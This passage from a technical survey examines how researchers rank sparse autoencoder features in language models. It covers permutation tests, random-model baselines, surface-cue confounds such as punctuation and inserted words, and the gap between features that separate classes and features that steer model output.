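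The solution is to treat the template, author or source document as the unit. In a permutation test, all texts from one template get the same shuffled label. The texts containing the stock phrase then all land in the positive class in half of the shuffles, so the feature's high score is no longer unusual. With held-out data, all texts from one template should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the phrase appears again in the test texts and appears to confirm the feature. If each negative text is a rewrite of a positive one, as in part of PoolBench, the shuffle should swap labels only within pairs. These rules reduce the effective sample from 1,000 texts per class to ten templates, and the only way to increase it is to collect texts from more sources.

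### Comparing with untrained models

A feature can pass all of these tests and still separate the classes for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they had not corrected for the number of voxels, they found some that seemed to respond. The paper recreates this with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its learned weights with random ones. Some combinations of its activations still correlated with the sentiment of 300 film reviews. According to the paper, a multiple-testing correction would probably remove those correlations.

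The paper trained sentiment classifiers on each layer of the real BERT, using 1,000 sentences, and on 100 copies with fresh random weights. Every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, though the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The random copies did well because a random network still passes on information about which words are in the text, and words alone reveal a good deal about sentiment and grammar. Multiple testing can't explain their scores.

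Shuffling the labels tests whether a feature is related to the classes at all, while randomizing the model's weights tests whether training the language model made a difference. The second test matters for claims about how the model represents a concept, but someone who only wants to sort texts can ignore it.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatic tests rated their features about as interpretable as those from the trained models. A sensible label for a top-ranked feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

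Trained and random models differ more in classification. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, classifiers on raw activations reached 94% accuracy for a trained Pythia model and 84% for a random one. SAEs for the trained model were also clearly better when a classifier could use only a few features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found little similarity between the features of SAEs for a trained model and for its randomised version. So training changes the features, even if their labels look equally plausible.

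Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One version froze the decoder directions at random values. Another froze the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, at random values. A third trained the decoder directions but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting point at 0.8 or above. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on classification with a few features (0.69 against 0.72).

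This suggests that a feature with a high separation score is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concepts. But the third version, which matched the original on interpretability, is less random than it sounds, because its limit leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. By comparison, in the Gemma model's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09 to a given concept.

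Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more frequent than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200, almost all of them among the most frequent. The best design recovered 43%. If real SAEs behave similarly, a rare concept may have no feature of its own, and the top-ranked features for it would be ones for related concepts and ones that scored well by chance.

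A researcher can check a ranking by repeating it with an SAE trained on a randomised model. Another option, which takes less compute and which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for interpretability in general, is to apply a random rotation to the activations at the chosen layer. The rotation keeps all the information in the activations but changes the directions that encode it, so the SAE's features no longer line up with what they learned to detect. Rotation may also make features fire much more or less often. The chance spread of AUC depends on the firing rate, so a fair comparison is between features that fire about equally often.

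## High scores from surface cues that differ between the classes

A feature's high score can pass checks using held-out texts, shuffled labels and an untrained model and still have little to do with the property a researcher wanted to study. This can happen because the two classes of text usually differ in many ways. If the positive texts are customer complaints and the negative texts are encyclopedia articles, features for anger will score highly, but so will features for first-person pronouns, exclamation marks and product names. Any difference between the classes other than the property of interest is a confound. Adding more texts from the same two sources makes the scores more precise but doesn't remove the confounds.

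### Full stops in AI-written text

One of the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used contains texts by people and texts by ChatGPT-3.5. A single SAE feature told them apart with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, which has no obvious connection with who wrote a text. The researchers had pooled by last token, so they checked how the texts ended. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space.

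For an on/off feature, an AUC of 0.82 requires a gap of 64 percentage points between the firing rates in the two classes (0.5 + 0.64 / 2 = 0.82). If 90% of the AI texts and 26% of the human texts ended in a full stop, a feature that fires only on full stops would score 0.82. It would score about the same on held-out texts from the same dataset, but about 0.5 if the spaces were trimmed and all the texts ended alike.

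This flaw can also be found without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the model's raw activations and ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text, where it too responded most strongly to punctuation. Since both methods learned the same shortcut from the same labels, the flaw is in the dataset.

Other cases are harder to diagnose. The best single feature for recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency had an AUC of 0.78, and its automatic description mentions strings of numbers and mathematical notation. That looks like a confound, but the description could be wrong. On a task about Italy, a feature described as responding to researchers' names had an AUC of 0.99, so it was almost certainly responding to something Italian.

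Wrong labels in a dataset can also lower a good feature's score. In CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature that seemed to fire on bad grammar had an AUC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent false positives were ungrammatical sentences labeled as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the official label on 25% of them. Here too, a logistic regression on raw activations found many of the same labeling errors.

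### A confound that replicates

Repeating a comparison on many datasets removes a confound only if some of the datasets lack it. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied a process reward model, which grades each step of a mathematical solution. Choosing steps by its grades helped ordinary mathematics models but not "reasoning models", which write out long reasoning before answering. To find out why, they looked for SAE features of the reward model that respond more to the reasoning models' solutions.

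The researchers scored each feature by its average activation on reasoning models' solutions, divided by the sum of its averages on both kinds of solution. A score above 0.7 means the feature is more than 2.3 times as active on the reasoning models' text. Three reasoning models, four other models and three sets of problems gave 108 pairs of collections to compare. A candidate had to score above 0.7 in at least 80% of 72 pairs. The researchers used the other 36 for validation, with permutation tests and a correction for the false discovery rate.

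This process selected 50 features. Ten responded to mathematical content or the structure of mathematical writing, and the other 40 responded to whitespace, unusual characters and other formatting. The strict selection couldn't remove the formatting features because formatting differed between the two types of model in nearly every comparison. The validation pairs also weren't entirely new, because they reuse collections that appear among the other 72 pairs. All 108 pairs come from combining nine collections from reasoning models with 12 from other models.

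The formatting features count as a finding in this study because its aim was to learn what the reward model responds to. At least 40 of the same 50 features would have been misleading as evidence about mathematical reasoning.

### Inserting words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues investigated whether the usual ranking procedure makes this mistake with reasoning features. Phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down" are more common in texts that work through a problem than on ordinary web pages. The researchers call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, doesn't fire on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and keeps firing on paraphrases of the reasoning.

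The ranking by Cohen's d addresses only the first condition. To test the second, Ma and colleagues inserted words into web text:

1. For each of the top 100 features, find the tokens on which it fires most strongly, on average, in the reasoning texts. Do the same for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens.
2. Insert some of these into ordinary texts from the Pile. The eight methods include putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the text, replacing random words with them, and inserting two pairs or one triple.
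3. Compute d between 500 texts with insertions and 500 without.
4. Classify the feature by the largest of its eight values of d.

Adding three words to a web page doesn't make it a chain of reasoning, so a reasoning feature shouldn't respond much. The paper calls a feature token-driven if d is at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5, weakly token-driven from 0.2, and context-dependent below that. The first three labels also require statistical significance.

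The study covers 22 configurations. The 14 main ones combine seven choices of model and layer with two sources of reasoning text. Six more come from three additional models, and two repeat one configuration with other ranking scores. The share of candidates that were at least weakly token-driven ranged from 45% to 90% in the main configurations and from 43% to 96% across all 22. The table shows the results for features ranked by d.

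| Model | At least weakly token-driven | Token-driven | Average d from insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, three layers | 72–90% | 39–66% | 0.76–1.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B, three layers | 45–83% | 23–54% | 0.54–1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% | 0.52–0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67–83% | 26–37% | 0.61–0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46% | 6–8% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56% | 1–2% | 0.21–0.28 |

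In a summary for general readers, Ma and colleagues write that shallow cues can explain most of the candidates. Across the 14 main configurations combined, 44% of the 1,400 candidates were token-driven, 12% were partially token-driven, 18% were weakly token-driven, and 26% were context-dependent. The first two groups make up 56%, so the claim holds for the main models even without the weak effects. It doesn't hold for the Gemma 2 models, where only 8% to 20% of the candidates showed a medium or large effect.

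A few inserted words can affect features more than real reasoning text does. At layer 27 of Gemma 3 4B, the top features for mathematical solutions had an average d of 0.89 between solutions and web text, but 1.47 between web text with and without insertions. In the Gemma 2 models, insertion produced only 34% to 44% of the difference between reasoning text and web text. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of weaker reliance on single tokens but don't explain it. The choice of layer probably isn't the reason, because they also used the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where far more features responded.

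### Searching for counterexamples

A context-dependent feature may still respond to a longer pattern, such as a sentence structure, that a few inserted words can't reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore examined up to 20 of these features per configuration with a language model, Gemini 3 Pro:

1. The language model sees the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts on which it fires strongly, and proposes what pattern the feature detects.
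2. It writes five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. A text counts as a false positive if the feature exceeds half its highest value on the reasoning texts.
3. It paraphrases reasoning texts that activate the feature, keeping the content and changing the wording. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the feature stays below 5% of that highest value.
4. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, stopping early after three false positives and three false negatives, and then gives a verdict on the feature.

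The language model labeled none of the 248 features examined in the main configurations "genuine", and it classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. It also rejected all 117 features from the three additional models.

One of the rejected features fires on the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". Its value was about the same whether the writer needed to solve a sum or wipe a table, and it did not fire when a paraphrase of a sum about marbles opened with "Start by noting" instead. Another feature fires on words such as "separately" and "individually", including in advice about packing china.

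### Why sparse features might favour cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. They describe the model's activations on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", which is the same in every reasoning text. The vector g stands for the rest of the reasoning, which varies from text to text. It consists of random, normally distributed amounts of k − 1 other directions, all at right angles to one another and to v₁, and its average squared length is 1. The SAE's decoder W contains exactly these k directions, and the feature values z minimise

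$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The second term is a penalty on the sum of the absolute feature values, as in early SAEs. Because the directions are at right angles, we can solve for each feature separately. The solution moves each coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is smaller than that.

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so every coordinate loses 0.2. The cue's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.8, which preserves 64% of its squared length. The rest of the reasoning starts with the same total size, but it is spread over many coordinates.

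| Directions that share the variation | Standard deviation of each coordinate | Squared length preserved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0006% |

With 100 directions, a typical coordinate is only half the size of the cut, so nearly all of them become zero. The theorem gives an upper limit on what remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2\right] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

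For 100 directions, u is 2 and the limit is 5.4%, while the exact value is 1.2%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K largest values. With K = 10 and 1,000 directions, at most 17% of the squared length remains.

The model is idealised, as they acknowledge. It takes the decoder as given, while a real SAE learns its directions and has far more of them than the activations have dimensions. The most important assumption is that g averages to zero, which means that reasoning texts share no direction except the cue. If reasoning had a stable direction with a strength of 1, the SAE would preserve it exactly as well as it preserves "wait". The theorem therefore explains how an SAE can lose a behaviour that has no stable direction, but whether reasoning is such a behaviour has to be tested experimentally.

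### How strong the evidence is

Chance produces few false alarms here, even though each feature is classified by the largest of eight effects. With 500 texts in each group, the d of an unaffected feature has a standard deviation of about √(2/500) ≈ 0.063. The lowest cut-off, 0.2, is more than three standard deviations from zero, so fewer than 1% of unaffected features would reach it on any of the eight effects.

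It is more worrying that part of the effect may come from the insertion disrupting the text, since Ma and colleagues describe no control in which they insert random words. In the one configuration where they compare the methods, putting tokens at the front had the largest effect on 70% of the features. Models often treat the first tokens of a text unusually, so random words there might also have raised some features' values.

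A normally inactive feature can also reach the cut-offs easily. As with Cohen's labels earlier, an on/off feature that never fires on the unaltered texts counts as weakly token-driven if it fires on only 2% of the altered ones, or ten texts out of 500. At 24% it counts as token-driven, even though the tokens most associated with it fail to activate it three times out of four. How strongly it fires doesn't affect the label, so its activation could be far weaker than on real reasoning.

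Ma and colleagues' activation values for one layer of Gemma 3 12B partly answer this objection. Insertion raised the average from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning texts, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning texts. Insertion seems to produce strong activations in some texts and a much smaller change in the typical one.

A harder problem is that words can be legitimate evidence for a property. If we insert three French words into an English web page, a feature for French should fire, because the page now contains some French. The test would probably classify that feature as token-driven, although most people would call it genuine. Ma and colleagues report no trial of their protocol on a feature already known to be genuine, so we don't know whether any feature could pass. Reasoning differs from French because three words are not enough to make an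 argument. Still, "wait" may mark the moment when the writer notices a mistake, and Ma and colleagues accept that such words can be a real part of how reasoning is expressed.

Some of the counterexamples, which the appendix shows for 20 features, are also debatable. In one text that is supposed to contain no reasoning, the writer is assembling a bookshelf and looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom. Many people would call that reasoning. In another case, the original text contains a plan for approaching a question about the ethics of AI. The paraphrase keeps the topic but only states that the risks are greatest during data collection, so a feature for planning should not activate on it. The same language model wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, so it may have counted its own mistakes as evidence.

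The search would also flag good features if it ran long enough. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of faithful paraphrases. If the attempts are independent, 50 of them would produce at least three failures 89% of the time, but ten would do so only 7% of the time. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of these took no more than two rounds, or about ten paraphrases. The speed with which so many features failed is better evidence against them than the fact that none passed.

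Finally, the definition of a genuine feature may be too strict for any feature to meet. If a model spreads reasoning over many features, or uses features that respond to both reasoning and its typical phrases, no single feature will meet all three conditions. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out either possibility. Their study is strong evidence that ranking features by d against web text is a poor way to find reasoning features, but weaker evidence that no such features exist.

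The use of web pages as the negative texts also matters, because some of the criticized studies used a closer comparison. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared models working on the same mathematics problems with and without step-by-step prompting, so both classes had the same topics. They also transferred features from one condition to the other to see how the answers changed.

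Two other criticised methods deliberately use words to select features. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* looks for features that are active around vocabulary associated with human reasoning. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first selects features that make certain keywords more likely, then ranks them by how well they control the output. Features chosen in these ways are likely to respond to words, so the disagreement is over whether the words mark real steps in the model's reasoning.

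None of these teams seems to have published a reply. But *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* shares some authors with the reward-model study, which attributes most of the selected features to formatting.

### Varying the property and the cue separately

The clearest way to separate a property from a cue is to collect texts with every combination of the two. The table shows invented firing rates for three features on such texts, where the cue is a set of phrases such as "wait" and "let's see".

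| Feature | Reasoning, with cue | Reasoning, no cue | No reasoning, with cue | No reasoning, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue feature | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Mixed feature | 85% | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| Reasoning feature | 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% |

A typical dataset consists mostly of texts from the first and last columns. Ranking features by the difference between these two columns puts the cue feature first with 85 points, followed by the mixed feature with 80 and the reasoning feature with 75. With all four columns, we can measure the effect of reasoning while holding the cue constant. Averaged over texts with and without the cue, that effect is 0 points for the cue feature, 40 for the mixed feature and 75 for the reasoning feature.

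Word insertion and paraphrasing approximate the two middle columns, but Ma and colleagues applied them only to features that had already ranked in the top 100. A reasoning feature that ranked 300th because cue features ranked above it would not have been tested. If the ranking data include the middle columns, such a feature can rank at the top.

Surface cues matter most when the property being studied is subtle. A difference in language or layout affects almost every token, while a lie may show in only one sentence. If the texts containing lies also have a different layout, layout features will usually have a larger mean difference than features for lying, especially with mean pooling.

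#### Using the texts already collected

Sometimes a dataset already contains all four combinations of class and cue, but in unequal numbers. In the dataset of AI and human writing, we could compute one AUC for texts that end in a full stop and another for texts that don't, then average the two. The punctuation feature would drop from 0.82 to about 0.5. A feature that fires on 50% of AI texts and 10% of human texts, whatever their last character, would keep its AUC of 0.70 and rank above the punctuation feature. This method requires no new texts, but it works only for cues that someone has thought of.

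To help find other surface cues, we can train a simple classifier on properties that require no understanding of the text, such as its last character, punctuation and word counts. In AxBench, word counts alone separated concepts almost as well as the best SAE features. When that happens, the dataset can't show that a feature detects anything beyond words. We can run a similar check with features from the start of the model, before it has combined information from different tokens, because individual tokens can explain whatever those features separate.

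If we suspect that particular words are raising the scores, we can delete them from all the texts and rank the features again. For example, if every nurse in a set of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man, removing pronouns and titles would show which features depended on those words, though first names might still reveal gender.

#### Matched pairs and better negative texts

Matched pairs control for many surface cues at once, including ones nobody has listed. To make each pair, someone rewrites a positive text to remove the property, changing as little else as possible. Agarwal did this for seven of the concepts in PoolBench. The score should compare each text with its partner.

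Suppose a feature has the value 100 on cooking texts and 10 on legal texts, and the property adds 5 to either. If each class has equal numbers of cooking and legal texts, the ordinary AUC is 0.75, because a legal text with the property scores below a cooking text without it. Within pairs of texts on the same topic, the text with the property always scores higher.

Rewriting can introduce a new confound. If people wrote the positive texts and a language model rewrote them to produce the negative ones, the classes also differ in authorship. Having the same model rewrite the texts for both classes reduces the problem.

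The texts used to choose features should include hard negatives, which contain the cue but not the property. AxBench used hard negatives only for testing, so they could not influence which features were chosen. The texts about wiping tables and packing china would be useful hard negatives for a new ranking of reasoning features.

No single negative set excludes every cue, so it helps to use several and rank features by their lowest score across the sets. A feature for "First, I need to" might have an AUC of 0.90 against news articles, 0.85 against encyclopedia entries and 0.55 against first-person accounts of housework. Its average is 0.77, but ranking it by 0.55 reflects that it barely separates the classes when the negative texts also contain the phrase. Ferrando and colleagues used the same rule across four types of entity. The rule fails if the positive texts have a cue that all the negative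 sets lack, as happened with the formatting in the reward-model study.

#### Paraphrases and new datasets

Measuring how often a feature still fires on paraphrases is more informative than searching for paraphrases on which it fails. A feature that fires on 80% of the original texts and 72% of the paraphrases depends little on the exact wording, while one that drops from 80% to 8% depends on it heavily. Someone who didn't write the paraphrases should check that they still have the property that defines the positive class. The originals should be a random sample of positive texts, because if we choose the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, its values will tend to be lower on any new version, even a perfect paraphrase.

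A second dataset from a different source can also expose cues specific to the first. For the Gemma 3 models, Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 features for mathematical solutions with the top 100 for answers to general questions. The two lists shared between 11 and 32 features. Two random lists of 100 from 16,384 features would share fewer than one on average, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. Still, most of the features appeared on only one list. A feature on both lists can still reflect a confound, because both sources contain formal phrases and announcements of what the writer will do next.

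A feature can fail to transfer without being a confound. The best feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found for the phrase "living room" did detect references to living rooms, but only in English. Its AUC fell from 0.99 on English sentences to 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

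Discarding features with irrelevant-looking descriptions didn't solve this. For the same task, Kantamneni and colleagues compared a classifier that used eight top features with one that used only the feature whose description seemed most relevant. The single-feature classifier's AUC on the French sentences was just 0.024 higher. Finding a feature for living rooms in any language would require including other languages in the texts used for ranking.

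## Whether a well-separating feature also drives the model's output

A feature can respond reliably to a property of the input and still have little influence on what the model writes. Separation scores use only the feature's activation values, which the SAE's encoder computes. The feature's influence on the output depends on its decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the model's activations, and on how the later layers process that addition.

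Researchers often use separation scores to choose features for steering. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to treat the features with the largest mean differences as the best candidates.

### Steering and ablation

Researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations or, as in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), by fixing the feature at a chosen value. Ablation sets the feature to zero. Because an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, replacing the original activations with it can change the output even when no feature is changed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore compares the reconstruction without the feature to the full reconstruction.

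Ablation tests whether the output depends on a feature where it normally fires. Removing Rare, which fires on 0.5% of positive texts, would not change the output on the other 99.5%. Steering tests how adding the feature's direction affects the output, including where the feature would never have fired.

Ranking features by their causal effect has its own confounds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks GPT-2 features by importance, and ablating one of the top 50 increased the model's prediction error by 0.0966 on average. When features aligned with the direction in which the activations vary most were excluded, the average effect for the new top 50 was only 0.0130.

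### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They first drew up a list of 20 tokens for each feature by applying the model's final output step directly to the decoder direction. This shortcut, called the logit lens, skips all the layers in between. They then found the token on which the feature fires most strongly in each of 20 to 100 texts. The input score is the share of those tokens that are on the list:

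$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{top-activating tokens on the list}}{\text{all top-activating tokens}}$$

The output score measures whether steering makes the model likely to write a token from the list. Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the largest feature value on that prompt. If the list's best-ranked token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the score is

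$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

In a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, a rank of 1,000 multiplies the probability by 0.996, so the output score nearly equals the increase in one token's probability.

Arad and colleagues gave 6,800 randomly chosen features from two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score, and found that few scored high on both. They show this in a scatter plot and don't give a percentage. A feature that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Another had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. In the layers between, both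 scores were low.

This doesn't mean that features with high separation scores rarely steer the model's output. The input score compares the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens its decoder direction promotes, so it doesn't measure how well the feature separates two classes. The hair feature might fire on "her long blonde", just before the word "hair". With maximum pooling, it would then separate texts about hair from other texts, despite its input score of zero.

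Steering a feature with a low output score can still affect the output. With the "primary" feature at medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher, which Arad and colleagues count as no steering effect. At high strength, it repeated the word "school", as if continuing from "primary".

Features often seem to promote something different from what activates them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had a language model describe what activates a feature and, separately, what the feature promotes. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 of the 250 Gemma-2-2B features examined. Of these 215 features, 29.3% had two descriptions with the same meaning, and 63.7% had descriptions with related but different meanings. For example, one feature fires on tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. For the remaining 7.0%, the evidence showed no connection,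 as with a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

These percentages depend on how one distinguishes the same meaning from a related one. Two researchers independently sorted 40 features and agreed on the category for only 70% of them. Still, many of the shifts make sense for a model trained to predict the next token. For example, place names often follow talk of tourism. A label based on activating texts can therefore be accurate but still be a poor guide to what steering will do.

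### Selecting features for steering

AxBench tests steering as well as detection. A language model gives each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The table shows results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature that supplied the concept, published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
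| SAE feature with the highest training AUC, published result | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE feature that supplied the concept, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a method trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The first two rows are the most direct evidence on whether features that separate the classes well also steer the model well. In AxBench, choosing features by AUC greatly improved detection but made almost no difference to steering.

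Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement from filtering by output score, but they compare their filtered results with the published ones. Their filtered score was 1.9 times their own unfiltered score at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the total gain over the published score was present before filtering. They suggest that the gain before filtering came from a different sample of instructions or from unstable ratings. They also used a different language model as the judge.

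The filter also makes the comparison with other methods uneven. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. The filtered average covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover every concept.

Liu, Li and colleagues tried the output-score filter on the smaller Gemma-2-2B and found no gain. They measured the average steering score while varying how many features each filter kept. Their own filter, in which a language model judged the descriptions of both ends, did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output-score filter, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter (1.232 / 1.305 ≈ 0.94). This suggests that a causal score from a single neutral prompt may not carry over to other settings, but it doesn't refute the result on the larger model,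 because the model, judge, instructions and rule for choosing the steering strength all differed from the original study. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* points out that steering effects can vary between prompts and sometimes go against the intended direction.

The size of a statistical association can also overstate a direction's effect on the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the largest statistical coefficients were about a hundred times as large as the measured steering effects of the same directions.

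#### Sets of features and their neighbours

Many steering methods combine a whole set of top-ranked features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four ways of choosing the set:

- the largest differences in mean activation
- the largest differences in firing frequency
- features that rank highly on both differences
- the highest mutual information between a feature's activations and the model's behaviour

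The researchers used each rule to choose features for steering Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B to resolve conflicts between sources of knowledge, change the sentiment of a text and avoid toxic language. Adding features helped at first, but success then levelled off or fell as the sets grew from 100 to 1,500 features. The researchers also made 32 sets by keeping the top 50 features and drawing 50 more at random from roughly the next 100. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100.

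A few sets could win by luck, since the best of 32 random results lies about two standard deviations above their average. This weakens the evidence against the rankings. Testing the winning sets on new prompts would show whether their advantage was real. The experiment also doesn't find the best possible set, so we don't know how far the rankings fall short of it.

The researchers' proposed improvement gives a rough lower bound. It adds features whose decoder directions are similar to those of highly ranked features, because feature splitting can leave some parts of a concept with low scores. This raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons on the two models, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points (1.4 on average). On the larger Gemma-3-12B, it helped in 11 of 12 comparisons.

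The choice of ranking rule often mattered more. For sentiment with Llama, success ranged from 45.1% for features that rank highly on both differences to 65.6% for mutual information. With Gemma-2-2B, the first rule did better, at 50.0% compared with 44.4% for mutual information. Testing several rules on the intended model and task therefore seems better than assuming that one is best everywhere.

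### Features that steer without firing

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) combined a separation score with a causal filter to find features that make a model refuse requests. They ranked features by how much more often each fired on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and kept the top 300. They then steered with each of these features and discarded those that barely changed the next-token probabilities.

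| Model | Features kept out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 75 |
| Gemma-2, all other settings | 100 in each |
| Qwen3-8B | 113 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 300 |

These numbers are weak evidence of how many well-separating features can steer the model's output. The filter required the absolute changes in probability to add up to at least 0.01, so moving half a percentage point of probability from some tokens to others was enough. A feature can pass this filter without having anything to do with refusal. The repeated figure of 100 for Gemma also suggests a cap on the count.

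They then steered with each remaining feature at increasing strengths until the refusal rate on 100 prompts had risen by 10 percentage points. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at layer 20, 73 of the 75 features produced this increase. But 59 of the 75 never fired on the 99 reference prompts, so at least 57 features increased refusals even though ablating them on those prompts would have changed nothing. It is unclear why these features were shortlisted, since the researchers took the reference prompts from the same pool they used to select the features.

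Some of these features may have caused refusals through their neighbours, the features with similar decoder directions, because adding one direction also moves the activations partway along similar ones. Features with many neighbours needed less strength, and the neighbours of the easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average direction of the selected refusal features. Khan and colleagues report no test with random directions, which would show how often steering in any direction causes refusals if it is strong enough. Their refusal detector looked for set phrases and missed 42.5% of refusals in a check, so some features probably needed less strength than reported.

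### Steering with the top reasoning features

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering test on Gemma 3 12B, using the three features that ranked highest for mathematical solutions at layer 22. They added each feature's decoder direction, scaled to twice the feature's highest value on reasoning text, and measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

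| Condition | Accuracy on AIME | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Steering with feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Steering with feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Steering with feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

A fall of 24 percentage points on GPQA is large, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. The percentages are consistent with 30 AIME questions and 198 GPQA questions, which would mean that steering with feature 0 reduced the number of correct AIME answers from eight to three. That drop could be due to chance, because even if steering spoiled five answers and corrected none, a two-sided test would give a probability of 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 6%. The GPQA results for features 1053 and 0 differ from the unsteered result by about 5.8 and 3.9 standard errors, too much to plausibly be due to chance. The change for feature 578 is within one standard error.

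The two large drops show that the push affected the model, but not what the features represent. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% right. The 13.6% for feature 1053 is well below that, which suggests the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. A strong push in almost any direction might do the same, and Ma and colleagues report no tests of random directions or other strengths. A real reasoning feature could also lower accuracy at twice its highest normal value and raise it at a lower one.

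Higher accuracy wouldn't have shown that the feature represents reasoning either. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "wait", and steering with it makes the model write "wait" more often. The model may then recheck its last step, making its answers longer and perhaps more accurate. The steering would have worked, but "reasoning feature" would still be the wrong label. Ma and colleagues argue similarly, citing earlier work in which simple wording changes considerably improved results on these benchmarks. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) likewise notes that the usual ways of selecting and validating features, including steering tests, generally don't distinguish abstract features from those tied to particular tokens.

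A more informative experiment would steer with the feature while preventing the model from writing "wait". If the model still checked its work more often, the feature would be doing more than promoting that word. Inserting "wait" without steering would show how much the word alone increases checking.

### Which uses need a causal test

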